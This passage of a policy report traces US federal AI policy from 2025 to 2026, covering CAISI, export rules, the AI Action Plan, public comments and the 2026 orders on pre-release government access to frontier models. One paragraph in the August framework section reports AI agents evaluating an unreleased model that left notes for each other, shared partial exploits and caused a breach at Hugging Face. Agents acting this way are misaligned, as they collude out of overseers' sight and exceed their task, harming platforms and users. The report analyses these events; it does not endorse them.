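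CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left in April 2026 after less than a week, and his successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) notes that no one gave a reason for Fall's departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Raman was still acting head that November, by which time the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

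The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An institution can survive a policy change and still do less, so judging what remains of the AI Safety Institute requires looking at its budget, staffing and published work as well as the statement that renamed it.

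### Guidance on workers, civil rights and consumers

Agencies withdrew several documents on AI and discrimination in 2025, mostly outside the review of Biden's AI order. In late January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down web pages on how employment law applies to AI in hiring. It had issued that guidance in 2022 and 2023, before Biden signed the order. The removal did not change the civil rights statutes, so employers who use biased software can still face claims under them.

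The Labor Department's guidance for federal contractors, which Biden's AI order had called for, lost most of its basis on 21 January 2025, when Trump revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by contractors as part of his campaign against diversity programmes. The guidance had largely explained contractors' duties under that order. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a notice withdrawing 67 guidance documents on many subjects, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores used to hire and promote workers.

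These cases make it hard to attribute the loss of civil-rights guidance to Executive Order 14179. Trump's orders on diversity and a general drive to cut guidance would probably have removed much of it anyway. The health department's rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes was better protected because it was a binding regulation under the Affordable Care Act.

### The national security memorandum and NIST's framework

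Biden's AI order also led to a national security memorandum, which he signed on 24 October 2024. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, limited how they could use it, and gave the AI Safety Institute a leading role in testing frontier models for security risks. Trump did not include the memorandum among the 78 actions he revoked, but in the order revoking them he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

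Neither the recommendations nor a decision on them had to be public, so the memorandum's absence from the January list shows only that Trump did not revoke it that day. Its status since then is unclear, including whether it lapsed with Biden's AI order and whether agencies still follow it.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's AI order, under a statute from the end of Trump's first term. Revoking the order therefore could not remove it. The framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so Trump's officials had few requirements to lift. In the AI Action Plan, however, they told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

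### The infrastructure order and the chip export rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025 to make federal land available for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Trump left it in place that month but revoked it on 23 July in Executive Order 14318, which set out his own policy for speeding up data-centre permits.

The export rule on AI chips took much longer. BIS published the "AI Diffusion Rule" on 15 January 2025, setting up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of some AI models. The rule had taken effect two days earlier, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to a decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Its legal basis was an export control statute rather than Biden's AI order.

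Two days before that date, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised to publish a formal notice, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). The rule legally remained in the regulations, though many people took the announcement as its end, and an exporter who ignored the rule was relying on the department's promise.

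BIS tried to replace the rule in 2026. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. According to the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of Biden's changes.

The obstacle seems to have been disagreement over what should come next. The draft would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Commerce Department had called Biden's system "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome. A former official quoted by Freifeld (2026) thought the withdrawal reflected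 differing views within the administration on how to combine AI dominance with national security.

BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS stated in the notice that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The interim rule removed the control on model weights and several licensing exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

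The same document also tightened controls. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. They also need licences to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In its press release (BIS, 2026), the bureau wrote that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The release did not mention the Diffusion Rule, so a reader relying on press releases would know that its rescission was announced in May 2025 but not that it had since happened.

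### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline for submitting it to Trump, so his advisers may well have submitted it on time. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Most needed further work by agencies, and publishing the plan did not by itself change any regulation.

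On frontier models, the plan was closer to Biden's policy than the wording of Executive Order 14179 suggests. It called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the most capable systems for national security risks, including their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to recruit more technical experts and examine foreign models for backdoors. The plan supported research into how models work and how to control them. It did not restore the requirement that developers report training runs and test results, so CAISI would see an American company's unreleased model only if the company agreed.

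The plan did not list the measures that Trump's advisers had reviewed under section 5(a), and the White House does not appear to have published a list since. Outsiders can connect a change to Executive Order 14179 with confidence only where an agency cited the order. OMB cited it in both of its memoranda. In his statement on CAISI, Lutnick credited "the direction of President Trump" and did not mention the order.

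## How industry and safety groups reacted, and the return of pre-release access

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, agencies had not yet made any other changes, so the first reactions were partly guesses about what he would do next. Companies and campaign groups set out fuller positions in March, after the White House asked for ideas for the action plan.

### First reactions in January 2025

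Conservatives and free-market advocates welcomed the repeal. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster", according to The Washington Times (2025). In the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Trump's actions "a good start" to ending federal attempts to monitor and control the design of new models.

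Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, reacted calmly. It pointed out on 20 January that agencies had largely finished the research, reports and internal guidance Biden had asked for. Gastfriend, its director, said the effect would depend on Trump's next instructions. In a second statement three days later, he called Executive Order 14179 "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. Most of this held up, since the OMB memoranda and the action plan did more to set policy than the order did. But the reporting requirement, which was a continuing duty, ended at once.

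### The comments on the action plan

OSTP asked the public on 6 February 2025 what the action plan should contain and accepted responses until 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 responses that March, and the White House (2025) announced "over 10,000" when it published them in April. NITRD, the federal research office that hosts the responses, gives the final count as 10,068.

The most useful count of what people asked for is IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from every submission. It found that:

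- individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions, or about 93%;
- about 95% of those individuals wrote about AI and copyright, often about its effect on artists;
- the full set contained 4,784 specific recommendations, of which 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 security and 605 the collection of evidence about AI's risks.

A recommendation could fall under several topics, so the topic counts overlap. The 605 recommendations on evidence of risks included calls for mandatory testing, incident reporting, and full funding for a centre of expertise such as the AI Safety Institute. Leading AI developers tended to avoid that topic in their submissions and focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement.

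Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, also used a language model to sort the same comments by outlook, and read 45 of them closely. They found that technology companies seldom argued for safety measures, with Anthropic a notable exception. Their "civil society" figures need some care because the category covers 9,318 of the 9,583 comments they kept and includes private individuals, trade associations and PepsiCo.

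Carvão and colleagues also call the comments "a representative snapshot" of American opinion, which goes too far. Pollsters try to question a sample that resembles the population, but these people volunteered, and anyone worried about copyright had a strong reason to write. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cited surveys showing that Americans are unusually mistrustful of AI. Those surveys don't show what Americans thought of Biden's order either, since someone can mistrust AI without having any view on the order.

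### What industry wanted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all endorsed the goal of American leadership and still wanted the government to be able to test frontier models. They disagreed about whether testing should ever be compulsory.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership on 13 March. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and would offer companies secure testing facilities and classified intelligence about threats. In return for taking part, companies would be protected from liability, including under state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the same bargain in an interview, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

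Anthropic (2025) went further on testing in its filing of 6 March. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with developers, and have NIST and the intelligence agencies design national security tests. It said developers "should be required" to test for critical risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. As an example, it reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Compulsory tests would cost less for a developer that already runs them, which lends some support to Sacks's later criticism of the company but does not make the evidence about Claude wrong.

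Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and welcomed a change under Trump. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) nonetheless lists substantial work for NIST, including voluntary evaluations, safety benchmarks and security protocols. The company also wanted "home government" testing, under which other countries would accept an American assessment instead of repeating it. It opposed compulsory disclosure of trade secrets and asked Congress and the administration to override state laws on frontier models. It recommended keeping the risk-management rules for AI in national security that Biden's officials had written.

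The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed any regulation of how developers build models. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that governments should punish harmful uses under existing law. They called reporting requirements "a competitive threat" to start-ups, some of which have no lawyer, but they wanted a new federal institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools.

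Trade associations took milder positions. According to Carvão and colleagues, the Business Software Alliance asked for a single "workable standard for AI governance" and supported voluntary accountability measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted public computing resources for researchers and carefully targeted export controls. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI developers support, described its work on best practices for managing the most serious security and public safety risks.

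Free-market groups supported the new direction, but some distrusted Trump's interest in ideological bias. Reason Foundation's *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan* warned that early regulation can prevent whole lines of development without anyone noticing. TechFreedom urged the administration not to define bias, because any definition would be "inherently political" and favour the government's preferred answers. Trump instead signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on the day the action plan came out, although IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, found that few organisations had made the subject a priority.

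### What safety groups wanted

Safety groups mostly presented their proposals as ways to achieve Trump's stated aims. In the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), Jason Van Beek, a former Senate Republican adviser, framed his main requests as protecting the presidency from "an out-of-control AI". He asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. He also wanted mandatory off-switches for advanced systems, government visibility into superintelligent AI, and NIST instructions on which security incidents companies must always report.

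The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's political arm, asked most directly for something like the requirement Trump had just ended. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, it called for "stronger reporting requirements" for frontier developers so that the government could see new capabilities and risks. But it also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls, which would have left less capacity for the testing that Anthropic wanted.

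In its filing of 14 March, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) recommended strengthening the AI Safety Institute and using federal contracts to impose safeguards, both of which Trump could do without new legislation. To win government business, developers of leading models would have to demonstrate strong protections against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. This would give officials some leverage, but not over companies willing to forgo the contracts.

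The plan published in July gave developers more of what they wanted than it gave safety groups. The IAPP compared it with comments from 755 organisations and found that it reflected their requests for AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and business. It lacked copyright guidance, privacy legislation and limits on high-risk uses. The plan supported federal evaluation of frontier models, which Anthropic, Google and Americans for Responsible Innovation had requested, but it included no moratorium, compulsory off-switch or reporting duty. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. In December 2025 Trump signed another order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

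### Civil-rights and consumer objections

Civil-rights groups worried less about frontier models than about software that agencies, employers, lenders and police already used. According to Carvão and colleagues, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said the results of unreliable systems included wrongful arrests, refused loans, lost jobs and worse health care. It wanted enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted agencies to invite public comment before adopting AI tools, especially for policing and surveillance.

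EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, called the removal of Biden's safeguards "irresponsible" and argued that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI. In the consumer group Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, the group's Robert Weissman called the repeal a "giant handout" to the technology industry. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more conciliatory, telling MeriTalk that agencies' work under Biden had largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities. The Trump administration's OMB memoranda on agencies' use of AI later supported her point by keeping most of the risk checks, though they dropped some of the individual protections that civil-rights groups cared about most.

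### Did the government lose its view of frontier models?

Opponents of ending the reporting requirement argued that officials would no longer know what the largest developers were building. Supporters of the repeal answered that the requirement burdened companies and stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. They could also point out that the government was still testing models by agreement.

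The government lost information, because a voluntary test of a finished model need not reveal a company's training plans, security measures or computing clusters, which Biden's requirement had covered. But officials could still learn something about frontier models. The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal, and Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it had confirmed its findings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet through voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

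The argument that the requirement would burden start-ups is weaker than Andreessen Horowitz suggested, because Biden's general threshold covered only very large training runs. The argument might have grown stronger with time. Americans for Responsible Innovation estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model had risen more than 1,000-fold since Trump's first term, so the threshold would have covered more companies over time unless the Commerce Department raised it. Trump withdrew the requirement before any court had ruled on the legal doubts about it.

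Events in 2026 put more strain on the voluntary approach. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had dangerous cyber capabilities, and the Center for American Progress traces that year's change in White House policy to the announcement. The Future of Life Institute argued that the model could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" and that only Anthropic's choice not to release it broadly prevented this. This is a good argument against relying on companies' restraint, but it isn't quite an argument for Biden's reporting requirement, which might have warned officials sooner but would not have let them stop a release.

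By May, the administration was seeking more access. Google and Microsoft agreed that month to let the government examine their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. CPO Magazine lists xAI as a third company with a CAISI testing agreement. So voluntary testing had continued, as the repeal's supporters said, but the government did not reach these agreements with three of the largest developers until sixteen months after the revocation.

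### The shelved draft and the June 2026 order

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to attend. He called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump said publicly he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

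On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical version of the May draft, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the draft, developers could give officials access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the main change was to cut this to 30 days. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines, but both versions ruled out compulsory licensing.

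| | Biden's reporting requirement (2023) | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Binding | Voluntary |
| How a model qualifies | Training above a published computing threshold | Classified tests of cyber capability |
| Who decides | Commerce Department sets the technical conditions | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
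| When | During training, and before it for planned runs | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main risks | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Licensing | No approval needed | Order expressly refuses any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" |

Access to a model lets officials run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's account, but reports come earlier and cover more kinds of danger. A capability test is a better guide to risk than a computing threshold, which can miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. But because the June tests are classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model qualifies.

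The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the NSA, an intelligence agency, was chosen over a civilian body such as NIST. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Voluntary rules can also become binding in practice without a new law if government buyers, insurers and customers begin to expect companies to follow them.

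Critics on the left and right disliked the order for opposite reasons. According to Lennett, Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticised Biden's order as rule by decree, called the idea that this order was voluntary a "continuing fiction".

### The August framework

Trump gave officials 60 days to develop the tests and a framework for working with companies. Both Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* put the deadline at 1 August 2026. Officials had finished the framework by the first days of August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. They did not publish it, although the framework itself is not classified.

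Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the arrangement. The deadline therefore seems to have been met in substance, but outsiders cannot check what the companies accepted. Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly wanted companies to submit versions close to launch rather than early ones.

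Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers may face less delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Biden's requirement made no exception for American open-weight developers, though it would have been hard to enforce against companies in China.

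A larger gap is that a review shortly before launch comes too late to catch problems during development, such as those behind a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May 2026, when agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble completing their tasks and began leaving notes for one another. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Biden's requirement applied from the planning of a training run, so it might have given officials an earlier warning, but only if the company had noticed the problem and reported it. The new framework does reportedly limit employees' access to a model for up to 30 days during the government's review.

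Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. In a post that Nolan quotes, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the rules could not protect the public if only the companies had seen them. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question its decisions. Even Thierer, an opponent of Biden's order, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. His complaint has some force, because companies could at least read Biden's thresholds and argue about them.

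### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). That day he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Stan reported that on 3 December Clayton's task force met six large AI and technology companies to set dates for their commitments, which include hiring auditors. Auditors partly address the Biden White House's concern that companies could not grade their own homework, although the companies will hire them.
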